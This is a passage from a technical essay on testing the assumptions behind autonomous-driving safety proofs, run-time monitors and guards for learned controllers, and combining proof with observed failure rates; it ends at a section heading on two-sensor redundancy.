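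In January 2022, the group writing the standard knew of only two such numbers in regulations. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

IEEE's working group has since written a guide to choosing and validating the values, in which it warns that the standard leaves out errors in sensing and prediction and doesn't guarantee that a whole system is safe. The standard also leaves out some assumptions that a proof may need. For example, the RSS theorem requires that the front car never reverses, which isn't among the standard's minimum assumptions for driving behind another vehicle. A developer could therefore comply with the standard and still rely on an unstated assumption.

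### Counting violations

To test a limit, a developer measures every recorded movement that the limit applies to and counts those that exceed it. If none of *n* independent cases exceeds the limit, the violation rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound.

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) counted violations of their prediction software's assumptions on public roads. The software calculates everywhere that nearby road users could reach in the next few seconds if they keep to those assumptions, some from physics and some from traffic law. On a Wednesday afternoon in March 2019, a BMW test car drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times. The software logged a violation whenever a measured movement broke an assumption.

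| Assumption | Share of detections that broke it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles stay below 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicles don't reverse at more than 1 m/s | 2.01% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Pedestrians accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists stay on the lanes in the car's map | 31.07% |

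The shares are out of 90,779 detections of motor vehicles, 15,650 of pedestrians and 4,770 of cyclists. These counts seem to include the same road user again each time the software updated its predictions, so one long manoeuvre could add many violations.

Many of these violations probably never happened. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of them to measurement errors and gaps in the car's map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist. The largest acceleration they measured for a vehicle was about 14.6 m/s², far beyond what ordinary brakes can do, and one vehicle supposedly reversed at about 36 km/h. If a developer accepted the 14.6 m/s² and used it as the braking limit, the safe distance in the earlier example would grow from 43.2 to 54.5 metres. But a developer who dismisses every odd value as noise will eventually dismiss a real one, so someone has to check the odd values against video or a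 second sensor. This is feasible here because 0.03% of the vehicle detections is only about 27.

Koschi and Althoff consider their limits reasonable because measured values that exceeded them did so only slightly on average. That seems right for vehicles but not for pedestrians. When pedestrians exceeded the acceleration limit, their acceleration averaged about 1.7 m/s², two-thirds above the limit. The limit on pedestrian speed, 2 m/s, is roughly where people change from walking to running, so a jogging pedestrian would exceed it.

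Other researchers have fitted RSS to the gaps drivers leave, which is different from testing its assumptions. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues proposed a method for doing this with recordings of everyday driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, to pick out pairs of cars that came too close. The minimum braking rate in that study, 6 m/s², comes from a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With the study's values, the RSS distance at 100 km/h is about 48 metres, close to the rule's 50.

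Such a fit can show whether a car that obeys RSS would blend into traffic. It gives no evidence that the braking limits are true, because how closely people follow doesn't show how hard the car ahead can brake. Drivers leave smaller gaps than official advice recommends. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that drivers in American recordings violated a three-second distance rule by around 10% on average. If a developer tuned the parameters until RSS allowed the gaps that people leave, the proof could rely on a braking limit that many cars exceed. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies the company's RSS software, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion.

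Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) took the more direct approach of measuring how road users move. They followed the IEEE 2846 method to derive limits for particular situations from uniD, a set of drone recordings made on a German university campus. But a limit set at the most extreme recorded value will eventually be exceeded. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the *n* recorded cases, each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to be the most extreme, so the next one has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the limit.

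### Checking whole movements

Even with reasonable limits on braking and speed, a model can be wrong about where a car will be in three seconds. *Conformance testing* therefore checks the model's predictions as a whole. For each recorded road user, the developer gives the model the road user's position and speed at one moment, calculates every position the model allows over the next few seconds, and checks whether the recorded path stays within those positions. If it doesn't, the model isn't an over-approximation of real traffic.

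In earlier work that Koschi and Althoff cite, the recorded paths of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians all stayed inside the predicted areas. The pedestrian test used an acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², which is stricter than the limit that 6.91% of the detections in Munich broke. The results can differ partly because the earlier test covered only people who were walking, and partly because a short violation hardly changes where someone ends up. A pedestrian who accelerates at 2 m/s² for a fifth of a second and then walks at a steady speed is never more than about 9 centimetres ahead of the farthest position that 0.6 m/s² allows. The allowance for measurement errors in the predicted areas can cover that distance.

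If a proof uses only the predicted positions, conformance is therefore a more relevant test than counting violations of the acceleration limit. A proof that uses the limit directly, as the RSS proofs do, still needs the violation count.

When a recorded path leaves the predicted area, the developer has to enlarge the model to include it. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) automated this step in November, in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They start with ordinary equations of motion and add a range of possible error to each uncertain quantity, such as the starting speed or an outside disturbance. An optimisation program then finds the smallest ranges that let the model reproduce every recording.

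Sometimes a model can't reproduce recorded driving, however wide its ranges are. For example, a model in which only the braking of the car ahead is uncertain can't reproduce a car that moves sideways. Such a failure is useful because it can reveal that the model lacks a variable or a behaviour, whereas counting violations only tests the limits already in the model.

Lützow and colleagues also bound the chance that a new recording falls outside the enlarged model. Suppose the program adjusts *d* ranges to fit *n* + 1 recordings. In general, at most *d* of these recordings determine the ranges. If one recording is left out at random and the program fits the model to the remaining *n*, the model stays the same and still contains the omitted recording, unless that recording helped determine the ranges. The chance that it falls outside is therefore at most *d*/(*n* + 1), and the same bound applies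 to a new recording from the same conditions. With a single range, this is the 1/(*n* + 1) given earlier.

For a simulated pendulum with five ranges, 500 recordings are enough to guarantee, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the model covers at least 95% of new cases. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. Lützow and colleagues checked such guarantees by repeating the fit on 2,400 batches of simulated recordings. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level in five batches, fewer than the roughly 24 the theory allows. They also tested the method on a simulated quadrotor and on data from an industrial robot, but not on traffic.

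Getting from 98% to the reliability that driving needs would take far more data. With five ranges, an average failure chance of one in 100 million requires about 500 million recordings. The recordings must also come from the conditions in which people will use the model. If testers stage the encounters, the guarantee applies only to encounters staged in the same way.

A car can drive more normally when the predicted areas it must avoid are smaller. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes software that predicts the area another vehicle will occupy from its recent behaviour. In simulation, the vehicle was inside the predicted area in 89% of 1,500 predictions, with 100% for predictions one step ahead but only 77% for ten steps ahead. Most errors occurred when the vehicle changed manoeuvres. The paper describes these errors as not critical because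 the software soon updates its predictions. However, a safety proof can't rely on the update, because a car that detects a lane change a second late may no longer have room to stop.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

If there are only a few recordings, a model can fit all of them and still omit something common. During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a method that uses the things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

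Suppose a developer has logged *n* conflicts, such as near misses and sudden braking, and sorted them into kinds. Let *p* be the probability that the next conflict is of a particular kind, and assume that conflicts are independent.

1. The chance that this kind is absent from the log and then comes next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next conflict is of a new kind.
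2. The chance that this kind appears exactly once in the log is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear once.
3. Dividing the second sum by *n* gives almost the first sum. The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, and the total difference is never more than 1/*n*.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conflict is a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, the number of logged conflicts. If 120 kinds appear once among 100,000 logged conflicts, that chance is about 0.12%. Chance variation in the count of 120 makes the plausible range roughly 0.10% to 0.14%.

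Even if only a small percentage of conflicts are of a new kind, a large fleet can meet many of them. A fleet that had one conflict every 100 miles would meet a new kind of conflict about every 83,000 miles. At Waymo's pace of 17 million miles a month, it would meet around 200 new kinds in the first month, though the number would fall as the log grew.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. It will be zero if the only kinds are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", because each will appear thousands of times, and 100% if every speed is recorded to the nearest millimetre per second, because no two conflicts will match. More ordinary choices also change it. Suppose 50 of the kinds that appeared twice happened once on a dry road and once on a wet one. Counting wet-road and dry-road conflicts as different kinds would add 100 kinds seen once and raise the estimate from 0.12% to at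 least 0.22%.

For testing a proof, it makes sense to define kinds of conflict by the assumptions they break, because a new kind does no harm to the proof if the model already allows it. The developer can look only at conflicts that broke an assumption and sort them by which assumption broke and why. The formula still works for this part of the log, as long as *n* remains the total number of conflicts. If 12 kinds of violation each appeared exactly once among the 100,000 conflicts, the next conflict has about a 0.012% chance of being a new kind of violation. The developer should fix the definitions before counting, because choosing them afterwards can produce almost any answer.

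The estimate does not measure how dangerous the missing kinds are, and it applies only to the conditions in the log. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses 24 types of traffic scenario derived from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving. The study had to exclude 16 of them because the highD recordings show only the main stretches of highways. A log from those stretches could be large enough to bring the Good–Turing estimate close to zero and still lack those 16 types.

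### Removing an assumption

A proof may hardly depend on some of its assumptions, so measuring them all equally well would waste effort. To find out which ones matter, a developer can delete one assumption and rerun the proof tool. If the proof still works, the theorem didn't need that assumption. If the tool finds a counterexample, such as a sequence of speeds that ends in a collision, the theorem does need it, and the developer can look for the event the counterexample describes in recordings.

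The calculation for the RSS following rule is short enough to do by hand. In the earlier example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, separated by the safe gap of 43.2 metres. With no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the counterexample is a front car that stops instantly, and the rear car hits it at about 51 km/h.

Weakening an assumption gradually gives more detail than deleting it. The table shows the effect of making one assumption at a time worse by a quarter, with the gap kept at 43.2 metres.

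| Change | Extra gap needed | Speed of the worst crash without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 19.3 m | 39 km/h |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 5.0 m | 23 km/h |
| Rear car responds in 0.625 seconds instead of 0.5 | 4.7 m | 22 km/h |
| Rear car accelerates at 3.75 m/s² instead of 3 while responding | 2.1 m | 15 km/h |

In this example the proof is most sensitive to the automated car's own brakes, not to the behaviour of the driver ahead. That is fairly good news, because the developer can test those brakes on wet roads and with worn tyres as often as necessary. The same method shows that with a longer gap of 50 metres, the proof would still hold if the front car braked at up to 11 m/s².

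Strauss and Mitsch gave a general proof that the RSS safety conditions are optimal. Under the same assumptions, requiring a shorter gap would allow a crash in the model. So in the worst case, the distances include no extra margin to make up for a false assumption.

Deleting one assumption at a time can be misleading. Suppose a model assumes that pedestrians never cross on a red light and also that a fence runs along the kerb. The theorem that the car never hits a pedestrian there can still be proved if either assumption is removed, so each looks unnecessary, but it fails if both are removed. A developer should therefore also try removing pairs and larger groups, though the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of assumptions. A tool may also fail to find either a proof or a counterexample. In the lane-keeping proofs, for instance, people had to supply the loop invariants by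 hand, so a failed attempt could mean only that nobody had found the right one.

Researchers can delete only the assumptions that are in the model. Rebuilding a proof in a proof assistant reveals some unwritten assumptions, as it did for RSS, but only those required for the mathematics.

### People who react to the car

Recorded driving supports an assumption about future driving only by induction. The braking limit that held in Munich on one afternoon in March may fail there in January, and the campus recordings may not represent driving in a city centre. More varied recordings can reduce this problem.

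Most of the recordings show people reacting to human drivers. As Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out, people may change how they behave around automated cars. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop, for example, may step out sooner. The recordings could describe ordinary traffic perfectly and still contain too few encounters with automated cars to test the assumptions about them, and collecting more recordings of the same sort won't help.

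Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a similar problem with a warehouse delivery robot. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the model has no data on the forklifts that use it. The robot's new behaviour has taken it to a place where nobody had checked the model.

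The evidence so far on how much this matters for cars is mildly reassuring for one kind of encounter, being hit from behind. In the insurers' count, human drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars no more often than they did other cars, and possibly less often. But the proof about following another car depends on the driver ahead and on anyone who moves into the gap, and the count covers only drivers behind.

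Recordings from automated cars on public roads partly fill this gap, and a company with a large fleet collects them every day. The recordings show how people react to the current software, so the developer must repeat the tests if the next version drives differently.

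## Checking the assumptions while the car drives

Recordings can show that drivers have rarely braked harder than 8 m/s², but not what the driver ahead will do this afternoon. The car can measure that as it happens. Engineers can use a *run-time monitor* to check whether conditions on the road still match the proof's assumptions. They can also use a *guard*, such as the proved safety controller for lane-keeping, which checks each command from the learned controller and either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one.

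Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that developers who use learned planners in real vehicles mostly limit them to higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, end-to-end controllers will probably need a similar arrangement.

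### Deriving the monitor from the proof

A developer who writes a monitor by hand can easily test the wrong thing. For example, a test for whether the car has hit anything fails only after the crash. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the test from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic. Its main example is a water tank whose level *x* must never exceed *m*. A controller sets the flow *f* to between −1 and 1 litre per second and makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds.

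1. The developer proves that every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and *m*. The model lets the controller choose any flow up to (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, which can't overfill the tank before the next decision.
2. The developer then asks the proof tool a different question. Given the readings before and after one cycle, does the model have at least one run that leads from the earlier readings to the later ones?
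3. The tool works through the model statement by statement and solves the differential equation, until only arithmetic is left. With a plus sign marking the later readings, and *t*⁺ for the time since the last decision, the result is:

   −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *ε*, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0

4. During operation, software puts the measured numbers into these conditions in every cycle. If the conditions hold, the model could have produced this step, so the proof covers it.
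5. If any condition fails, the software switches to a fallback action from the verified model, such as draining the tank.

By induction, a tank that started at a safe level and has passed the test in every cycle is still safe. The limit on *f*⁺ checks the controller's command, and the equation for *x*⁺ checks that the water level changed as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer also extract the controller's part as a separate test that runs before the command takes effect, so that a command that fails can be blocked.

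In a simulation of a water tank, the controller chose an unsafe inflow after four seconds. The guard rejected it and drained the tank. Later, water flowed in slightly faster than the controller had commanded, and the full test detected this at the end of the two-second cycle. A test of the commands alone would have missed it, because the command itself was acceptable.

Real sensor readings never satisfy an equation exactly, so the developer has to widen the model to allow for sensor errors and small disturbances. The resulting tests can still be short. For a model of cruise control, the proof tool KeYmaera X took about three seconds to derive the part of the test that checks the controller, a formula with 78 operators. The full test for the same model had 1,111 operators, and people had to guide an older tool through much of the derivation.

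In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs from the model to the executable code of the controller and its monitors, and ran the result on off-the-shelf robots. Such proofs still assume that the surroundings fit the model, and the monitors test this assumption while the robot moves.

### What the car can do after an alarm

One condition is that the speed of the car ahead falls by no more than 8 m/s for each second between two readings. If the car brakes at 10 m/s² from 20 m/s, its speed a tenth of a second later is 19.0 m/s, below the model's minimum of 19.2 m/s. With perfect sensors, the monitor would raise an alarm at once. But if each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.25 m/s, the monitor must tolerate an extra drop of 0.5 m/s to avoid false alarms, and readings a tenth of a second apart will usually pass. To be certain of detecting the violation, it has to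 compare readings more than half a second apart.

In the earlier example, with the rear car 43.2 metres behind, that delay does no harm on a dry road. The proof assumed that the rear car would brake at only 4 m/s². If it can brake at 8 m/s², and does so as soon as its response time ends, it stops about 24 metres short of the front car. It could even brake at 4 m/s² for the first three seconds, then at 8 m/s², and still just avoid a crash.

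The rear car has this reserve only because its brakes are better than the proof required. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s on ice, where the rear car can brake at 1 m/s² at most. The model assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 2 m/s². If the rear car holds its speed for half a second before braking, the safe gap is 30 metres. Then the front car reaches a cleared strip of tarmac and brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car hits it at 18 km/h, and an earlier alarm would not help, because the rear car was already braking as hard as it could.

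Mitsch and Platzer address this with a third test, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe by the next cycle. If it could, the fallback takes over while there is still room. This works only for deviations within the developer's chosen limit, and the car must always keep some distance in reserve. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to systems with incomplete sensor data, has a similar condition. Its monitors detect a violation at the earliest point, but the model guarantees a recovery only if the fallback had stepped in when the violation began.

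An alarm can protect the people in the car when the fallback can do more than the proof requires. A developer can measure this extra capability before the car is on the road, and it matters at least as much as the monitor's speed.

### Dropping models that observation refutes

A car doesn't have to fall back when one model fails if it has another. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own proof and ModelPlex tests. In every cycle, the controller may take only actions that all the remaining models permit. It then drops any model whose predictions don't match what happened, which leaves it more actions to choose from in later cycles.

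The system is guaranteed to stay safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. An accurate model never fails its test, so it never drops out, and the controller therefore takes only actions that the accurate model permits.

Fulton and Platzer tried this on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor made the car accelerate or brake more or less than its controller commanded. In 1,000 training runs, their method had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method. They also describe a version that favors actions for which the models predict different outcomes, to find the right model sooner.

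This suits unknowns such as the strength of the car's own brakes, because one gentle press of the pedal can refute several candidate models. It is much less useful for limits on other drivers. A model in which the car ahead may brake at up to 10 m/s² permits everything that a model with a limit of 8 m/s² permits, so gentle braking cannot refute it. A controller that starts with both models must therefore always keep the longer gap.

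The candidate models may also all be wrong. The published algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so with no models left it permits every action, for the same reason that contradictory assumptions prove anything. The theorem excludes this case, but a car would need a separate fallback for it.

### The objection to guards

One of David Manheim's critics argued that a provable gate around a network would either stop the car from driving normally or let through actions that nobody could prove safe. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues make this objection more precise in *Certified Control* (2021). They want a guard to be *verifiable* (small enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when it has to) and *sensitive* (preventing crashes across a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional guard can't be all three, because it has to work out for itself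 what is on the road.

Snow makes it hard to build a guard that is both simple and reliable. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to whatever reflects its beams, including snowflakes. A simple guard could brake if 10% of the beams came back from close by, but a motorcycle might block fewer than that and go undetected. With a lower threshold, the guard would brake for snow on an empty road. Distinguishing snowflakes from obstacles reliably takes software that is much harder to verify. The same trade-off affects existing systems. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may brake too late to prevent a crash, while a guard that applies the RSS rules can avoid needless braking and still detect real dangers only by relying on the car's full perception software.

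Tolerance matters for safety too. A guard that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly brakes once in a million decisions will brake wrongly about every 28 hours of driving. Stopping can be dangerous, as shown by the crash around the Waymo that had stopped on a San Francisco freeway.

Jackson and colleagues reply that finding evidence is hard but checking it can be easy. In their design, the main controller has to prove its case each time. To drive on, it submits a *certificate* containing the action and a selection of LiDAR points that show a clear path. The scanner signs its data digitally, so the controller can choose points but can't invent them. The guard then checks three things:

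- No point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach the edges of the lane on all sides.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

The controller can leave out the snowflakes because enough beams pass between them. But if it misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and omits that too, the branch leaves a gap, and the guard rejects the certificate. If an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps is inside the stopping distance, at least one of the checks fails.

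The group tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches, and the guard behaved as intended. The guard's code was 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 on the controller's side, all but 98 of which belonged to two general-purpose libraries. The group proved the 32 lines correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

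This answers the objection well for stationary obstacles of a reasonable size. It doesn't cover a thin pole, and the guard can't tell a paper bag from a rock. Someone could also step into a path that is clear now, so a full certificate would still need assumptions about how people move. Jackson and colleagues add that their approach requires a controller whose decisions a designer can justify by a logical argument, which they contrast with end-to-end learning. That seems a smaller obstacle than they suggest, since a separate program could select the points for an end-to-end network. If that program failed, the car would stop unnecessarily, but the guard's check would be just as strong.

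A guard that relies on the car's perception can still prevent many crashes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that applies five rules, including an RSS-style stopping distance, to a learned controller's commands in a simulated car. Each rule limits the throttle, brake or steering, and the guard picks the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. On routes with unfamiliar hazards, the car completed 81% without a serious fault, compared with 71% in published results for the same network without the guard. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%.

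With the guard, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and the car ran out of time more often. On familiar hazards, where the network already drove well, the guard made the results slightly worse. In one case the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and no permitted command was left. The guard stopped the car, because a guard of this kind can block a bad plan but cannot produce a better one.

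The critic was partly right, because this guard slowed the car and prevented only about half of the collisions with fixed objects. But it required no retraining, and a developer can trace each of its interventions to a rule.

### A written rule against a learned one

Guards that rely on perception need not be learned themselves. Given a map of where everything is, a short program can use geometry to check whether a planned path crosses another car. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a network trained to judge paths would do better than such a program.

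The driving network generates a path together with a video of the next few seconds. A second network predicts from camera images which areas are drivable and which will contain vehicles. The geometric checker simulates the car along the path and tests its four corners and centre against the predicted map at every step. If the path leaves the road, hits something or comes within 40 centimetres of doing so, the driving network generates another path, and the checker keeps the better one.

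On 12,146 recorded scenes, the geometric checker raised the driving score by 0.30 points, from 90.69 out of 100. The two best learned checkers raised it by 0.23 and 0.26. These differences are too small to show that the geometric checker is better, but they give no reason to prefer a learned one. In a fairer comparison, a learned checker received the same predicted map and 66,385 labelled examples. It scored 0.01 points lower than the geometric checker, with a 95% interval from 0.15 lower to 0.14 higher.

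The number of bad paths the checker catches matters more for safety than the average score. Yu and colleagues measured this on 5,300 paths from scenes in which the driving network had failed, using the true map. The checker caught 79% of the collisions and 63% of the departures from the road that the benchmark's official program identified. It almost never raised a false alarm about leaving the road. It missed so many departures partly because it tests only five points of the car, on a grid of 40-centimetre squares. A developer could fix that with a finer grid and more points.

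Errors in the predicted map are harder to fix, and they can make a correct rule give the wrong result. The predicted distance to the edge of the road was off by half a metre on average. When the checker used the predicted map to choose between paths, it corrected serious failures in 53 scenes and introduced them in nine. Most of the errors that remained, including those nine, came from the map.

Yu and colleagues also used the checker during training, to teach the driving network which of its paths were unsafe. This raised the score by 0.92 points, three times as much as checking at run time. After this training, running the checker on the road added nothing measurable. The network improved, but a controller trained to satisfy a checker will tend to make the mistakes that the checker misses, so a developer who wants an independent safeguard should keep at least one check out of training.

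### Shared sensors and missing variables

Many monitors take their readings from the same perception software as the controller. If that software misses a pedestrian, the controller drives on, and the monitor detects no mismatch between the road and the model. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this risk by also using radar, which can detect a solid object without recognising what it is. In one test, the network drove towards a wall with a picture of open road on it, and the guard braked in response to the radar returns. Certified Control uses a guard that doesn't rely on the perception software, but it still relies on the scanner. A second kind of sensor helps as long as the two don't fail for the same reason, such as heavy snow.

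Variables that the model leaves out are a more basic problem. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the tank's monitor stays correct however quantities outside the model, such as the water's temperature, change. That is convenient when the quantity is irrelevant, but a monitor derived from the RSS rule for following measures speeds, gaps and times. If the car drove down into a flooded underpass, the monitor would raise no alarm until the car was already in the water and the water began to affect how it moved.

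The monitor is good at detecting wrong numbers in the assumptions. It also detects behaviours that the assumptions omit, if those behaviours affect something it measures. It can detect a missing variable only once the omission has consequences.

### How well cars recognise the unfamiliar

*Novelty detection* tries to solve this problem without a list of variables. Software records the network's internal activity on its training data, then scores how unusual the activity is for each new scene. A high score could trigger the fallback, whether the cause is a flood or a kangaroo. This depends on the network representing new things differently from familiar ones. Thomas Dietterich doubted that anyone could guarantee that, and recent measurements support him.

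Advani, Hogale and Kumar (September 2026) tested whether such scores predict errors in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They compressed the internal activity to 128 numbers per scene, or per camera in one case, and estimated how common each combination was in training. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. This chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a coin toss.

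| What the software used | Predicting bad plans | Predicting bad lane maps |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal activity | 0.500 to 0.526 | 0.636 to 0.729 |
| Internal activity, after training on known failures | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| The network's outputs (for plans, also the car's motion and route command), after training on known failures | 0.900 | 0.825 |

A plan counts as bad here if it strays more than two metres on average from what a human driver did, or if it causes a collision the human avoided. Novelty detection was useless for identifying the planning network's bad plans. It worked better for the network that draws lane maps, but not well enough to rely on. The strongest detector for that network flagged 16% of the scenes, and the average error in the remaining scenes was only about 6% lower than in all scenes.

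Software trained on examples of failure did much better, and it did best when it used no information from inside the network. Even so, when a monitor of this kind rejected the riskiest fifth of the plans, 17% of the rest were still bad, compared with 31% before. Its score was also much lower, about 0.70, for plans that came within a metre of another road user, which are the failures that matter most. Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor can predict errors in the car's heading quite well just by recognising turns, where such errors are common. On sharp bends, every monitor was close to guessing.

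An important limit of the study is that its test scenes came from the same collections of recordings as its training scenes, so most of the failures happened in fairly ordinary traffic. In unusual scenes, such as a flood or a kangaroo on the road, novelty scores might do better than they did here, while monitors that learn from known failures might do worse, since nobody can train them on a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Advani and colleagues also studied only two networks, and neither was controlling a car.

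For now, a developer can use such scores to pick out recordings for people to examine, or to make a car slow down somewhat more often when it should. The scores can't replace an assumption in a proof, because the proof would need a limit on how often the detector misses a dangerous new situation, and estimating that limit requires a sample of situations nobody has thought of.

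## Combining proof and observation in one safety argument

A proof can be useful even if its assumptions sometimes fail. A developer who can limit how often they fail can also limit how often the car has the crashes that the proof rules out. The developer then has to watch for cases where the assumptions fail, which may be easier to study than crashes.

### The sum of the failure chances

According to the theorem about following another car, the car never hits the car ahead if assumptions A hold on the road and the running system satisfies condition C. So if it does hit the car ahead, either A failed or the system departed from C. This gives a limit on the chance of such a crash:

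*P*(crash) ≤ *P*(A fails) + *P*(system departs from C)

The limit holds even if the two failures are linked, for example because ice causes both. Adding their chances then counts the overlap twice, which can only make the limit higher than necessary. The limit applies only to crashes that the theorem rules out.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) builds an argument about pedestrian safety by adding up the chances that parts of the car misbehave. It sets stricter limits for faster impacts. Those below 10 km/h may happen at most once per 100,000 hours of driving, and those above 40 km/h at most once per billion hours. For urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h, the paper assumes that the car meets a pedestrian in the road about once per 1,000 hours, so the car could hit 1% of these pedestrians at under 10 km/h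 and still meet the first limit. Suppose someone has proved that the car hits nobody as long as its sensing, planning and braking all behave as specified. The car then meets that limit if their chances of misbehaving add up to no more than 1%.

The proof also assumes a maximum speed for pedestrians. Krook and colleagues do not check this assumption, though they acknowledge that someone must check it for the roads in question. A complete sum would include the chance that a pedestrian moves faster than the model allows, which theirs omits.

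The limits for faster impacts are also harder to meet than the 1% suggests. At one pedestrian per 1,000 hours, a limit of one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours allows the car to hit only one pedestrian in a million that fast. The proof does not limit the impact speed once an assumption has failed, so the whole sum has to stay below one in a million unless the developer can show that most violations lead only to slow impacts. The developer can sometimes calculate this. In the earlier example, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8 led to an impact at 23 km/h at worst.

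### When the sum saves driving

Suppose a developer wants to show that a car hits the car ahead less than once per 10 million hours. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound requires 30 million hours without such a crash. With a proof, the developer can allow each term in the sum half of the target, or one failure per 20 million hours. Showing this for one term takes 60 million hours without a failure. But two separate claims at 95% confidence give only 90% confidence that both are true. Each claim therefore needs 97.5% confidence, which raises the requirement to about 74 million hours. If all the evidence had to come from driving this car, using the proof would require about two and a half times as much driving.

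The proof helps when the developer can get the evidence more easily elsewhere. How hard other drivers brake depends little on the software in the developer's car, so ordinary cars that log their own braking could supply the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the average American driver spends just under 300 hours a year on the road, so about 250,000 drivers would cover 74 million hours in a year. The developer can test the car's own brakes on a track. The developer can also drop an assumption, but the car must then drive more cautiously. With no limit assumed on how hard the front car brakes, the safe gap in the earlier example grows from 43.2 to 68.2 metres, and the proof no longer depends on that limit.

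Some of this evidence also remains useful after a software update. Krook and colleagues point out that developers can check sensing on recorded data, and that the recordings remain relevant when other components change. A developer who rewrites the planner can therefore prove the new planner safe and keep the evidence about sensing. A crash record, however, reflects how the whole car performed before the update.

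If C describes a learned controller's behavior and nobody has proved that the network behaves that way, the second term needs at least as much evidence as the original claim. The developer has to run the network to find out how often it departs from C. A proved guard reduces the problem to failures of the guard, its sensors and the brakes.

Splitting a claim into factors can also seem to reduce the driving needed when it doesn't. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately simple example with a target of less than one collision per 100,000 km. The car meets the target if stationary objects block the road less than once per 100 km and it fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Showing the second figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 objects without a failure. Meeting that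 many on the road would take about 300,000 km, the same distance as testing the original claim. The developer can reduce the driving by placing objects on a test track or finding them in recordings, but then has to show that they resemble the objects on real roads.

In that example, the car gets several chances to detect each object as it approaches. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use only the lowest failure probability for a single measurement, because whatever hides an object in one picture may hide it in the next. If the chances were independent, five of them with a failure rate of one in 1,000 each would all fail together once in a million billion times.

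### The square-root saving from two sensors

In their safety argument, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on multiple chances to detect a danger, because those chances come from different kinds of sensor. They claim that about 100,000 hours of data can support a rate of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours.

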